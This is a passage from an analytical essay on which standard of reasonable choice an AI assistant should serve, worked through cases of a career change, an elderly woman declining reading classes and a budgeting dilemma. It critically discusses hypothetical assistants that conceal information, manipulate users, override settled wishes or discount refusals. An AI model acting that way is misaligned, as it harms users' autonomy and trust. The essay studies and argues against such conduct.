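Ruth could settle this by saying which of her preferences she wants to prevail. She wishes she were braver, so a filter based on her meta-preferences would exclude a ranking that puts the job first only because she is afraid. Franklin and colleagues mention the easier case of people who have racist or sexist instincts and wish they didn't. An assistant that ignored those instincts would be doing what its principal wanted.

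But Ruth also wants to be someone her daughter can rely on, which counts against risking £30,000. Franklin and colleagues note that people seem to want their ethical views to be consistent, and suggest that this is a third-order preference. That preference might give Ruth a reason to reconcile her two wishes, but not a reason to give up one rather than the other.

A meta-preference can also be mistaken even when nothing conflicts with it. Suppose Ruth wants to be braver only because she has spent months watching videos of successful people who left their jobs. The filter would let the makers of the videos influence her career, apparently with her approval. She might reject the wish if she knew where it came from, but she or her assistant would first have to notice the videos' influence.

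### A reasonable person in Ruth's situation

Another approach is to ask what other people could sensibly want in her place. Romero-Medina (1998) reports in *More on Preference and Freedom* that Pattanaik and Xu judge the value of having a choice by the preferences that "a reasonable person in the agent's situation" could have, rather than by the agent's own present or future preferences.

They derive two ways of ranking menus from this idea. The first counts the options in each menu that at least one reasonable ranking would put first there. The second pools the two menus, finds every option that at least one reasonable ranking would put first in the pool, and counts how many of these each menu contains. Suppose one menu contains Ruth's job and the workshop, and another contains jobs at three call centres. Every reasonable ranking puts the call centres below both of her present options, but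 reasonable people disagree about which call centre is best.

| Rule | Job or workshop | Three call centres |
|---|---|---|
| Count first choices within each menu | 2 | 3 |
| Pool the menus, then count first choices | 2 | 0 |

Counting within each menu gives the absurd result that the call centres offer more freedom. Pooling corrects this, but both rules fail on an example from Romero-Medina. Under either rule, a prisoner who can choose between beheading, hanging and the electric chair is freer than one who can choose only between hanging and the electric chair. Romero-Medina would count only options that a reasonable person might choose if every alternative were possible. Since any reasonable person would rather stay alive in prison, both menus score zero.

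His rule has its own problem, because it depends on options that nobody has offered. Suppose every reasonable person in Ruth's situation would most like to build boats on a council salary with a council pension. No such job exists, but because it is conceivable, both of her real options would score zero, the same as the call centres. Romero-Medina's remedy is to remove the top option from every reasonable ranking and count again until the menus differ. Ruth's menu then scores two and the call centres score zero.

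All of these rules depend on what "reasonable" excludes. Romero-Medina says that a reasonable person may have any preference that isn't contradictory or illogical. But if every consistent ranking is admissible, each option comes first in its menu under some ranking, and both of Pattanaik and Xu's rules reduce to counting the options. Excluding too many rankings causes different mistakes. If a designer admits only the rankings of a devoted planner and a devoted boatbuilder, and both put part-time work second, adding it to Ruth's menu doesn't change the menu's score. Yet someone who is torn between two careers could sensibly put part-time work first. Pattanaik and Xu designed their rules to measure freedom, so an assistant can't use them to decide which career to favour. The job alone and the workshop alone each score one.

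The designer also has to decide what counts as part of Ruth's "situation". Her savings and her daughter presumably do. If her love of boats and her worries about money also count, the reasonable person is more or less Ruth, and thinking about this person adds little. If they don't, the test shows only what would be reasonable for anyone with her finances and family. Almost anyone could reasonably want to avoid losing their home, but wanting to give up a salary to work in a cold shed in January may be reasonable for Ruth and not for her brother, who hates the cold and has no interest in boats.

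Costella distinguishes objectively reasonable preferences from subjectively reasonable ones, but her distinction is not quite the same as the one here, because some of her subjective tests depend on what other people prefer. Staying at the council could pass those tests because Ruth's neighbours would do the same, but that would be weak evidence about what is reasonable for Ruth.

### What would a good assistant do?

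Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply the standard to the assistant's conduct instead of Ruth's rankings. They argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, and that everyone with a stake in those norms should negotiate and agree on them. A good general-purpose assistant would help Ruth make an informed choice without manipulating her or assuming that it knew what she wanted. It would also respect her values and those of other people. They think developers already do something similar. People who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether the answers are helpful, harmless and truthful, not whether they would personally want them.

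Under these norms, the assistant must not hide the workshop's accounts because it thinks Ruth should stay, or conceal the part-time deadline because it thinks she should leave. If the choice between careers is hard, the assistant should leave it to her.

This seems right but incomplete, because the norms still depend on judgements about Ruth. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests, so the assistant has to work out whether her resignation letter reflects her values or only her temper. They also want the assistant to let her values change in "normatively acceptable" ways, but they admit that the line between legitimate and illegitimate change isn't obvious.

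It may not be clear which role the assistant has, either. A financial planner would tend to emphasise the pension, and a careers coach might emphasise Ruth's six years of wanting to build boats. If the council supplied the assistant, the assistant's norms might include persuading staff to stay. Ruth and her colleagues would probably object if they took part in negotiating those norms. But people could also agree that assistants should generally discourage risky career moves, which might be bad advice for Ruth.

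### Writing down what is worth choosing

*Full-Stack Alignment* proposes explicit models of what people find worth choosing, which it calls "thick models of value". They record people's reasons as well as their rankings, and they restrict what can count as a value. The paper compares this to grammar, which limits how people can form sentences but not what they can say. It describes four kinds of restriction:

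- A value has to be about the right sort of thing. For example, it might have to be part of living well and not just a means to something else, which would exclude "acquiring wealth".
- It has to be connected to real life, for instance because someone arrived at it by dealing with a moral situation.
- It has to pass a basic test of fitness. Honesty might pass because it is useful to many people in many circumstances.
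- It has to improve on another value. If honesty and tact conflict, respect for the listener might explain when each should come first.

Suppose Ruth tells her assistant that she wants to earn a higher salary, escape the rat race, do work that produces things that last, and be dependable. A higher salary is a means to other things, and "the rat race" is a slogan that could stand for several complaints, so the assistant would ask what she wants the money for and what she wants to escape. It could keep the other two as values.

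*Full-Stack Alignment* describes a method of this kind that Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues have tried. A language model interviewed people about what they pay attention to when they make a difficult choice. One question was how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people first wanted it to tell her what the Bible says, but on reflection cared about things like whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. The participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another in that situation would become wiser. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

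That result is encouraging, but people can find a process fair even when they have been misunderstood. The interviewer might also suggest a value that the person then accepts as her own. *Full-Stack Alignment* lists the difference between real moral assistance and subtle manipulation as an open question.

With this approach, Ruth supplies the values and researchers decide what form they can take. The approach gives no answer if making things that last favours the workshop and being dependable favours the council. She might find a broader value that includes both, such as doing careful work that other people rely on, but there may not be one. The restrictions could also exclude something she cares about. If she still wanted to be rich for its own sake after thinking hard about it, a model that treated wealth only as a means would misrepresent her.

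### What reason permits and what it requires

None of these standards determines which career Ruth should choose. But a standard of reasonable choice can permit an option without requiring it. Saying that Ruth could reasonably join the workshop doesn't imply that she would be unreasonable to stay.

A stricter standard lets the assistant settle more comparisons, but it is harder to defend. When the designer required only that resigning with no plan come last, six rankings remained, which settled three of the six comparisons. If the designer also required the job to come first, two rankings would remain, which would settle five. But the designer would then have to show that anyone in Ruth's position who joined the workshop was making a mistake, and nothing in her story shows that.

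Sometimes only one choice is reasonable. Suppose Ruth's friend offers her two contracts that are identical except that one makes her personally liable for the workshop's debts. Someone who cares most about boats and someone who cares most about a pension would both prefer the other contract. The assistant can firmly warn her against the one with the liability, even though it has no view on whether she should join the workshop.

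This also shows how a standard can be normative without requiring anyone to know what is good for Ruth. It is normative because it concerns which choices deserve weight, not just which ones she is likely to make. Courts use a similar rule when they exclude a confession that the police obtained with threats. The judge doesn't need to know whether the accused is guilty, only that threats make a confession a bad basis for a verdict. Similarly, an assistant can give little weight to a letter Ruth dictated in a rage, or to enthusiasm it created by showing her pictures of boats, without having any opinion about boatbuilding.

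The standard can also be Ruth's own. Brandom describes a view, which he associates with Kant, that norms bind people only if they acknowledge them. On this view, a norm that people acknowledge can give them reasons to do things they don't feel inclined to do. If Ruth accepts that she shouldn't make important decisions when she is angry, her assistant can remind her of this when she gets angry.

Standards like these are not completely neutral, since even favouring calm reflection is a value judgement. Tests based on what a person has "reason to value", in Amartya Sen's phrase, may require such judgements more often. Even so, Ruth could meet every standard described here and still end up poor and lonely in a failing workshop. She might have wanted the workshop for years, endorsed that wish, read the accounts and had an excellent assistant. Anyone who thinks she should still have chosen differently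 needs a view about what is good for her.

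## What does it cost to define reasonable choice by what is objectively good?

Edith is 71 and can barely read. Her parents took her out of school at 12 to look after her brothers, and her son now deals with her letters. The local library runs free reading classes. Her AI assistant, which she talks to through a speaker, could book her a place. Edith says reading was never for people like her and that she doesn't miss it.

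None of the standards that applied to Ruth gives the assistant much reason to disagree with Edith. Her preferences are consistent, she has held them for decades, and she knows what the classes involve. Another year of reflection would probably not change her mind.

A designer who still thinks Edith should learn to read could define reasonable choice by objective goodness, meaning what is good for a person whether or not she wants it or would want it. If literacy is objectively good for Edith, she is making a mistake when she declines the classes, even if she is content to do so.

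### Why wants can be a poor guide

Sen has long argued that people who grew up with few opportunities and little hope come to accept deprivation more easily than people who grew up with more. Philosophers call desires that change in this way adaptive. A system that gives people what they want will do the least for people who have learned to expect little. Bob came to prefer farming after his government banned the medical schools, so someone could have recorded his earlier preference, but Edith has never wanted to read. A designer could add to her admissible set a ranking that favours reading, but would first have to decide that she had good reason to want to read.

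People who have never been deprived also want things that are bad for them. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) points out that users may prefer flattery to the truth, or a quick answer to understanding. Training a system to satisfy those preferences may teach it to flatter. Better information doesn't always help, because someone who understands all the consequences could still want to harm herself.

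An objective target would also remove one motive for manipulation. If an assistant aims at Ruth's approval, it can succeed by showing her pictures of boats until she approves of the workshop. If it aims at her health, changing her opinion of the workshop achieves nothing by itself. (It might still manipulate her into taking more exercise.)

### Sugden's objection to Sen

Sen's capability approach judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be, such as read or be well fed. Sen calls these doings and beings "functionings" and focuses on the ones that people have reason to value. The word "reason" lets him say that Edith lacks something important even though she doesn't want it.

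In *What We Desire, What We Have Reason to Desire, Whatever We Might Desire*, Sugden (2006) compares Sen with the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. Both believed that freedom is an important part of well-being, and that people's desires can be a poor guide to well-being because desires adapt to circumstances. Sen therefore links a person's well-being to her freedom to choose what she has reason to desire, and he looks to democratic politics for a collective judgement about what it is rational to desire. Sugden worries that society, or some theorist, could then decide what is best for people and restrict their liberty on that basis.

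Sugden sides with Mill. As Sugden reads him, Mill would let people act on whatever desires they have, within limits set by a fair initial distribution of resources. Mill saw no need for a collective judgement about what is ultimately valuable in life. Edith hardly had a fair start, so someone who holds this view could argue that society owes her a free class, while denying that anyone else should decide whether she goes.

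*Reconciling the liberal tradition in normative economics* (Qizilbash, 2021) sets out Mill's reasons for leaving the final decision to the person. Mill thought that ordinary people know far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can. When society overrules someone for her own good, it relies on general presumptions, such as that literacy is good for people. These presumptions may be wrong, and even when they are right, people may misapply them to an individual. Others may offer a person advice, or even press it on him, but "he himself is the final judge".

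This argument is weaker against an AI assistant, which might come to know a great deal about one person. After five years in Edith's kitchen, it could know how often she waits days for her son to read a letter and what she loses by waiting. Sugden's contractarian argument does not depend on who knows more, because under it each person judges what benefits her.

Mill's views also support Sugden less than Sugden's contrast suggests. Qizilbash's earlier *Capability, Happiness and Adaptation in Sen and J. S. Mill* (2006) observes that Mill recognised that people adapt to limited opportunity, and that he distinguished contentment from happiness. Edith may be content without being happy. Mill also held that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who have experienced both. In Edith's case, that might mean asking people who learned to read late in life. But Mill did not think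 their answer would entitle anyone to make her go to the library.

Sen replied to Sugden in the same volume of *Utilitas*. In *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach*, Qizilbash (2011) argues that Sugden's criticism succeeds against a narrow reading of Sen's approach, but that Sen himself rejects the approach when it is read that way because it leaves too little room for liberty. Sen had earlier proposed a condition he called minimal liberty. It requires that at least two people each be decisive over at least one pair of options, so that if the person prefers x to y, society should prefer x to y as well. If "Edith goes to the class" and "Edith stays at home" are such a pair for Edith, her preference settles the matter, even if everyone else agrees that she has reason to read.

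A broader reading of Sen can include commitments like this, and Qizilbash thinks Sugden's criticism has less force against that reading. But the strength of this defence depends on how much the commitments protect, and minimal liberty protects only one pair of options for each of two people, without specifying which pair.

Sugden also cites the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who lists ten central capabilities that she thinks everyone has a right to. Qizilbash replies that Nussbaum follows Mill in leaving people free to act on whatever desires they have, as long as they don't harm others. He adds that Sen and Nussbaum both recognise the danger that people who apply their ideas will restrict liberty. That danger is especially relevant to an AI assistant, which has to apply its designers' chosen theory many times a day.

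### Overriding a settled wish

Defenders of objective goodness can reply that a good assistant would make literacy available to Edith without forcing it on her. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) draws this distinction using the example of time off work. Someone who could take time off but chooses longer hours because he finds his job fulfilling is living by his own idea of a good life, but someone who works the same hours because he has no alternative is deprived.

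This answers the objection as long as the assistant can leave the decision to Edith. But suppose she asks it to read out a letter from her bank. It could read the letter at once or help her sound out the first line. If it always reads for her, she will go on depending on it. If it makes her practise, it overrides a wish she has held all her life, and on the strict definition it is right to do so. Most people would probably want it to read the letter.

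The defender could allow overriding only in special cases. In an example that London and Heidari adapt, two friends are talking on an underground platform, and one of them, absorbed in the conversation, jumps onto a train going the wrong way. The other pulls her off. London and Heidari think that such interference with a competent adult is justified when it meets four conditions:

- The helper knows what the person would choose if she could make an informed and considered choice by her own values.
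- The person doesn't know some fact that would lead her to choose it.
- There is no way to tell her in time.
- The burden of the interference doesn't outweigh the risk it prevents.

Pulling someone off a train meets these conditions, but injuring her to keep her off it does not. In a similar case from Mill, someone who sees a stranger about to cross an unsafe bridge may seize him if there is no time to warn him, because the stranger doesn't want to fall into the river. If the stranger might cross safely, Mill would normally allow only a warning.

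Ruth's angry resignation letter doesn't meet the conditions. She knows she has no other job, and the assistant has time to ask whether she would rather wait until morning. Edith's refusal doesn't meet them either, because she isn't missing a fact about the classes. In the train and bridge examples, the helper gives the person what she already wants. So people's willingness to accept that kind of interference isn't evidence that they would accept a system that overruled their values.

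### Goods that leave a person cold

Suppose Edith learns to read, reads for a year, and gets nothing from it. On the objective definition, her life has still gone better in one respect, but it is hard to see how it has gone better for her, and not just by someone else's standard. The same objection applied to ideal advisers when they recommended things the actual person did not care about.

The best reply is that a person may not care about something because she has been deprived of it. Edith cannot easily care about novels she has never been able to read, and she might love them after a few months. A designer could therefore require only that a person would come to value something after a fair trial. This compromise is sensible, but it makes the definition depend on the person's responses again, and the designer would have to say how long a fair trial lasts.

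A person can also reasonably choose something that is worse for her. If Ruth spends her savings on her daughter's degree and retires poor, she may have made her own life worse, yet few people would call her choice unreasonable. A system that defined reasonable choice as choosing what is good for oneself would have to treat her generosity as an error. A designer could avoid this by adding "being a devoted parent" to the list of things that are good for Ruth. But if the list counts every sacrifice that people admire as a benefit to the person who makes it, it no longer describes what is good for her in any ordinary sense.

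### Which goods, and how much of each?

Laukkonen and colleagues sort theories of the good life into four families. Hedonic theories equate the good life with happiness, and conative theories equate it with getting what one wants. Objective list theories hold that some things, such as close relationships and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they desire or enjoy them. Perfectionist theories emphasise virtue and the excellent use of human capacities. Philosophers have argued about what makes a life good for more than 2,500 years, and a designer who needs a definition soon will not settle the debate.

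Agreeing on a list would not be enough. Suppose two designers agree that security and accomplishment are both good for Ruth, and even agree on the scores:

| | Security | Accomplishment |
|---|---|---|
| Council job | 8 | 3 |
| Workshop | 3 | 9 |

If security has weight w and accomplishment has weight 1 − w, the job is worth 3 + 5w and the workshop is worth 9 − 6w. The workshop is better when w is below 6/11, or about 0.55. A designer who gives security a weight of 0.5 would steer Ruth towards the workshop, and one who gives it 0.6 would steer her towards the job. Although their weights differ by only 0.1, each would have to tell her that the other choice was a mistake.

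Defenders can fairly reply that people disagree less about extremes. Hardly anyone thinks that chronic pain, hunger or total isolation is good for a person in itself, though Ruth doesn't need an assistant to tell her that.

### Could evolution have misled us about what is good?

Designers might also be wrong in ways they cannot detect. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, imagine someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that she was once given a pill to make her believe it. Her belief could still be true, but it is no longer justified. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to values. Natural selection strongly influenced what people value, and it favoured whatever helped them reproduce, whether or not it was truly good. So people's values are unjustified, even if some happen to be right.

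For example, ancestors who felt that raising children is good for parents presumably left more descendants, so people today would probably feel this even if it were false. A designer who puts family on the list of objective goods because it seems obviously good is relying on a feeling that natural selection would have produced anyway.

Some debunking arguments apply only to a single value, such as the value people place on revenge, while others apply to all of morality. Dale and Saad stress that these arguments are very controversial. Some philosophers object that the same reasoning would undermine too many other beliefs, and a person may do better to reject an argument that would overturn most of what she believes. The size of the error also matters, because a system that follows human values may still do tolerably well if those values are only roughly right.

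Dale and Saad argue that designers cannot avoid the problem by aiming at preferences instead. People may want their AI systems to take such evidence into account, or to defer to experts who do. A procedure for combining preferences may also rest on ideas about fairness that evolution produced. Some philosophers hold that moral facts depend on human attitudes, in which case evolution could not have led those attitudes so far astray, but someone could try to debunk that philosophical claim too.

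Still, the objective definition seems more vulnerable to the evolutionary argument. Even if natural selection explains why Ruth likes working with her hands, she does like it, and a system that predicts what she would choose has made no error. A system that treats craftwork as good for her, whatever she thinks, needs a justification, which the evolutionary explanation may undermine. Dale and Saad say there may be nothing wrong with aligning a personal assistant with its user's preferences if the assistant can significantly affect only that user. They are more worried about systems that could shape humanity's future.

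The arguments might also change what an AI system does. Suppose a system aims at whatever is truly good for people and can reason about what that is. Dale and Saad warn that it might learn from good arguments against favouring one's own group, then go too far and discard justified beliefs about the importance of friends and family. Such an assistant might regard Ruth's concern for her daughter as unjustified.

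Dale and Saad recommend that systems err towards changing their values too little. They also suggest giving power to a "parliament" of AI systems that think differently and can act only when most or all of them agree. To test this, designers could train three copies of GPT-4, one to reason from overall welfare, one from duties and one from common-sense morality. The designers would show the copies invented evidence that evolution explains the belief that early death is bad, then ask them to vote on killing someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget. If the vote had to be unanimous, one vote against would prevent the killing. The approach assumes that doing nothing is usually safe, and Dale and Saad admit that it works badly for motorway driving. It would also work badly for Ruth if the deadline for part-time work passed while the parliament disagreed.

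### When "no" stops counting

If the target is what Edith would choose, her refusal is evidence about that target, and stronger evidence if she has heard all the arguments. A system that targets what is good for her can instead attribute the refusal to her childhood.

Suppose the assistant starts out 80 per cent confident that the classes would be good for Edith. It thinks that she would refuse with probability 30 per cent if they would be good for her and 90 per cent if they wouldn't. When she refuses, its confidence should fall to

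(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.57

A second refusal, if it were independent of the first, would reduce the assistant's confidence to 31 per cent. Now suppose the assistant believes that deprivation has taught Edith to refuse with probability 90 per cent, whether or not the assistant is right about what is good for her. Its confidence then stays at 80 per cent however many times she refuses, and she has no way to tell it that it is wrong about her. The arithmetic is correct, and the theory of adaptive desires makes the assumption about her refusals seem plausible.

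One defence of the objective view is that people can be wrong about what is good for them and later find out. Edith could try one lesson, and researchers could ask other people who learned late whether they were glad they did. A careful designer would state in advance which responses would count against the system's view. Laukkonen and colleagues want systems to show their uncertainty and point out trade-offs, because a system that always appears certain becomes an authority. These are good precautions, but a designer could adopt the objective definition without taking any of them.

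### The power to write the list

If millions of people use assistants that share one list of goods, whoever writes the list gains some influence over all those people. Laukkonen and colleagues report that Chinese law requires generative AI to align with core socialist values set by the Communist Party. Companies that consult the public still make the final decision. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and changed parts of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, where public opinion differed from its policies. It rejected other proposals, such as allowing erotica, because it considered them too risky.

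Preference-based systems don't remove this power, since someone has to decide which preferences count. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly argue that AI safety rules contain value judgements that developers rarely acknowledge. A published list of what is good at least gives people specific claims to dispute. But it is harder for Ruth to correct a company's mistake about what is good for her than one about what she prefers, because she has to win an argument with the company about the good life rather than just say what she prefers.

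### Giving objective goodness a smaller role

Using objective goodness only to exclude extreme options would reduce these problems. An assistant could refuse to help someone starve herself, for example, without having a view about careers. This requires much less agreement about ethics and gives less power to whoever writes the list. It would still disadvantage people with unusual but settled wishes. London and Heidari think that society may reasonably prohibit some very dangerous activities, such as climbing steep mountains without safety gear, but they would require a ban for the climbers' own sake to meet the conditions for justified paternalism. Under those conditions, it would be hard to justify stopping a climber who knows all the risks and still wants to go.

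Another option is to treat goodness as evidence about what a person would choose. Most people want to be healthy and to have friends, so an assistant that knows little about Ruth can assume that she does too until she shows otherwise. This avoids nearly all the drawbacks, because her own choice remains the target. But it also loses the main advantage, because once the assistant knows Edith well, it will conclude that she would not choose to read.

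London and Heidari combine an objective minimum with respect for each person's own plans. The minimum comes from Nussbaum's ten capabilities, which include bodily health, practical reason, affiliation, play and control over one's environment. In their view, an AI system must always leave a person some way of living above the minimum on all ten, whatever she values. She may still choose to live below the minimum if she has a real alternative.

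Above the minimum, the person's considered values take over. London and Heidari score each way of living separately on each of her goals, because they don't assume that one number can represent a whole life. Ruth's options might look like this:

| | Making things that last | Being dependable |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the job | 2 | 9 |
| Join the workshop | 9 | 3 |
| Go part-time | 6 | 7 |
| Resign with no plan | 1 | 1 |

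The first three are her "maximal" lives, because no available option is at least as good as any of them on both goals and better on one. London and Heidari require the system to leave her, for each maximal life, an option that is at least as good on every goal. If the assistant conceals the deadline for part-time work, she has no option left that offers at least 6 on the first goal and 7 on the second. London and Heidari count information as a resource, so concealing the deadline breaks their rule. Removing the option to resign with no plan would not break it.

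This is probably the most useful of the compromises, because it protects Ruth's options without choosing her career. It also protects Edith's access to the library, since literacy plausibly falls under another capability on the list, "senses, imagination and thought". But it relies on the person's well-informed and considered values, which are as hard to identify here as they were for idealised choice. The model also treats those values as fixed. If Edith's childhood taught her to place no value on reading, the system must keep the classes available, but her scores give it no reason to encourage her to go. London and Heidari offer their conditions as a shared vocabulary for AI developers and ethicists, and don't intend anyone to program them into a machine.

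The philosopher Iason Gabriel doubts that anyone who found the true moral theory could persuade everybody else of it, so he asks instead how people who disagree could fairly choose principles for AI. They could look for principles they already accept for different reasons. Human rights are a promising candidate, because religious believers and secular liberals can both support a right to protection from violence. Rights against harm have wide support but give little guidance about what a system should actively pursue. Rights to goods such as education give more, but fewer people support them.

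Another possibility is John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe. Somewhat more tentatively, he thinks they would want opportunities for human control, because they would know they had lives of their own to lead. Someone behind the veil could turn out to be Edith, a person misled by flattery, or a contented hermit whom others keep trying to improve. She might well choose an assistant that mentions the reading classes more than once but never enrols anyone without asking.

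A fair procedure is better than any list of goods at dealing with disagreement and with the power of whoever writes the list. But it doesn't show what is good for Edith, and it can produce bad principles. Fair procedures are also better suited to setting rules for assistants in general, which are much like norms for a role, than to choosing between Ruth's two careers.

### Aiming at flourishing with permission

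*Positive Alignment*, by a group that includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and universities, makes the fullest recent case for giving AI systems an aim of this kind. It argues that safety rules set only a minimum standard, so a system could obey every rule and still leave its users more dependent and less able to think for themselves. It draws a comparison with medicine, in which doctors promote health as well as treating disease, and proposes that developers build systems that actively support human flourishing. One measure it suggests is whether an assistant helps people complete a task while also building their skills to do it alone. Edith's assistant faces this choice with her letters.

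They would define flourishing by combining four families of theories. One of these is about getting what one wants, so their aim is only partly objective. They also accept that a good life may include struggle and suffering, and that what supports flourishing varies with age, culture and wealth.

They answer the concern about paternalism by arguing that people should decide for themselves what a system optimises, which they call "consented guidance" as opposed to "technocratic imposition". One person could choose an assistant that only follows instructions, and another could choose one that resists her impulses when they conflict with her long-term goals. They liken the second kind to a good lawyer, who knows more than the client but leaves the final choice to her. They also want many institutions and communities to oversee and adapt AI systems, so that no single company decides what a good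 life is.

Consent removes much of what is objectionable about overriding people. If the man who reads the news in bed has asked his assistant to hold him to an early night, the assistant has his permission to push back when he wants to keep reading at midnight. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open what should happen when a system's view of someone's long-term flourishing conflicts sharply with what she wants, and who has the standing to define flourishing.

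The arrangement works best for people who already know they want help. Edith doesn't think anything is missing from her life, so she has no reason to choose an assistant that would encourage her to read. She will probably never get guidance if it is off by default. If it is on by default, she will get it because someone else decided that literacy was good for her, and she may not know she can turn it off.

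## What should an assistant do when it cannot tell what the person would reasonably choose?

Hannah has £500 a month left after rent and bills. She says she is saving for a £2,400 trip to Japan and wants to go in a year. But she gets home at eight and hates cooking, so she orders a £16 delivery about 25 nights a month. After six months of saving, she has £90. She gives her AI assistant access to her bank account and asks it to manage her budget.

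To pay for the trip, she would have to save about £200 a month. A dinner she cooks herself costs £4, so that means cooking on about 17 of those 25 nights. On payday the assistant can put £200 into savings or leave it where she will probably spend it on noodles. What it should do depends on its target:

| Target | What it recommends |
|---|---|
| Stated preference | Save the £200 and cut deliveries to about eight a month |
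| Revealed preference | Keep paying for 25 deliveries and give the trip little weight |
| Purification | Cancel a second delivery subscription that she has forgotten about, but leave the £200 alone unless ordering is clearly an error |
| Idealised choice | Do what she would choose after seeing that delivery costs £4,800 a year, which is probably to save more |
| Potential preferences | Choose a plan that does well whether she turns out to care more about Japan or about easy evenings, if there is one |
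| Opportunity | Keep the money where she can spend it on either, and don't block the delivery app |
| Reasonable-person standard | Make sure she never goes overdrawn, and otherwise allow either saving or ordering |
| Objective goodness | Depends on the list: health may favour cooking, and rest may favour delivery |

The assistant can cancel Hannah's forgotten subscription at once. Only a very literal reading of revealed preference counts against this, because she keeps paying. The £200 is harder because what she says conflicts with what she does, and most of the other targets need more information or a further judgement. Even if the designer has chosen a standard of reasonable choice, the assistant may not know what Hannah would choose by that standard.

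### Acting, asking and taking a step she can undo

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 0.6 probability that Hannah would reasonably choose to save, and that a wrong action would lose her 10 units of whatever matters to her. She could spend a year cooking to save for a trip she didn't want that much, or miss the trip to Japan because the assistant wrongly left the money alone.

| What the assistant does | Expected loss |
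|---|---|
| Puts the £200 in an account that is locked for a year | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| Asks her and follows her answer | 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3 |
| Puts the £200 in an account she can withdraw from | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 |

The second row is based on a loss of 2 for the time and irritation a question causes Hannah, and a 90 per cent chance that her answer is right. If her answers are right with probability q, the expected loss from asking is 2 + 10(1 − q). This is more than 4 when q is below 80 per cent, so asking is then no longer worthwhile.

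Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this kind of calculation into a general rule. An assistant should ask only if it expects the answer to improve its decision by more than the loss from asking. Hannah's answer would lower the expected loss from a wrong action by 3, from 4 to 1, and asking adds a loss of 2, so the assistant should ask.

Whether the assistant should ask depends on how confident it already is and how serious a mistake would be. If it were 75 per cent sure that she would choose to save, acting would have an expected loss of 2.5 and it shouldn't ask. When a mistake means a loss of 10, asking is better than acting only if the assistant's confidence is between 30 and 70 per cent. At 60 per cent confidence, if a mistake meant a loss of 1, the expected loss from acting would be 0.4 and no question would be worth asking. If a mistake meant a loss of 100,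 the expected loss would be 40 from acting and only 12 from asking. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) makes the same point about people, who should care most about uncertainty when mistakes are serious.

Dong and colleagues tested their rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. How much a question burdens someone also depends on what else they have to deal with. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that compete for one person's attention, where an agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. Hannah's assistant could sort out her subscriptions first and save its question about Japan until she is less busy.

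The account she can withdraw from does better than either alternative because a mistake there does little harm. If the assistant is wrong, she moves the money back and has perhaps suffered one declined card on a hungry evening, which the table counts as a loss of 3. Once this account is available, asking is no longer worthwhile, because even a perfect answer could reduce the expected loss by only 1.2, while asking adds a loss of 2. This account would also score higher than the locked one on measures of human power, since she could still reach either goal.

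*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that compares the value of asking with the value of acting, including what it would learn if the user corrected it afterwards. When corrections were easy to make, it often estimated that a question would add nothing. On a set of household tasks without such corrections, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a system trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did slightly better than a system that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models were worse at judging when to ask, and they asked less often when they reasoned more.

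But a step that Hannah can undo is cheap only if she notices it. Suppose there is a chance r that she overlooks a wrong transfer until it is too late, in which case she loses the full 10. The expected loss is then

0.4 × [3(1 − r) + 10r] = 1.2 + 2.8r

This is still lower than the cost of asking unless r exceeds about 64 per cent. A message saying "I've moved £200 to savings, and you can move it back here" would keep r low with very little effort.

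The assistant also has to be careful about what it infers if she does nothing. Suppose she would leave the money in savings 90 per cent of the time if saving was right and 10 per cent of the time if it was wrong. If she leaves it there, the assistant's confidence that saving is right should rise from 60 to 93 per cent. But if she rarely looks at her accounts, she might leave it there 70 per cent of the time even when saving was wrong, and the assistant's confidence should rise only to 66 per cent.

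### When the answer depends on the day

The case for asking depends on Hannah's answers being fairly accurate, which is doubtful when her preferences conflict. She says she obviously wants to save while reading a guidebook on Sunday afternoon, but says she obviously wants noodles when she has just got off the bus at eight on Tuesday. Either answer may express only her mood.

Suppose her answers are right 90 per cent of the time when she gives her considered view, and 50 per cent of the time when she is only expressing a mood. If half of her answers are of each kind, 70 per cent are right overall, and the expected loss from asking is 5, compared with 4 from acting straight away. The two losses are equal when a quarter of her answers express only a mood. In the worst case, she is so keen on Japan on Sundays that she would say "save" whatever her considered view was. The assistant then learns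 nothing from asking, and the expected loss is 6, because the question adds 2 to the 4 from acting straight away.

The assistant could ask on several different days to see whether the answers agree, but two questions already cost 4, as much as acting without asking. Repeated asking can make sense if the answers will guide many months of budgeting. Even then, if Hannah says "save" on Sunday and "noodles" on Tuesday, the assistant still has to decide which answer to trust.

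Research on asking users questions mostly doesn't address this problem. Dong and colleagues represented what the user wants as a single hidden state, and in their flight task each user had a fixed formula for scoring flights. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used a language model to play the user and told it what the user intended. Both sets of results are good evidence about people who know what they want and haven't fully said it. Hannah has told the assistant a great deal, but what she has said is inconsistent.

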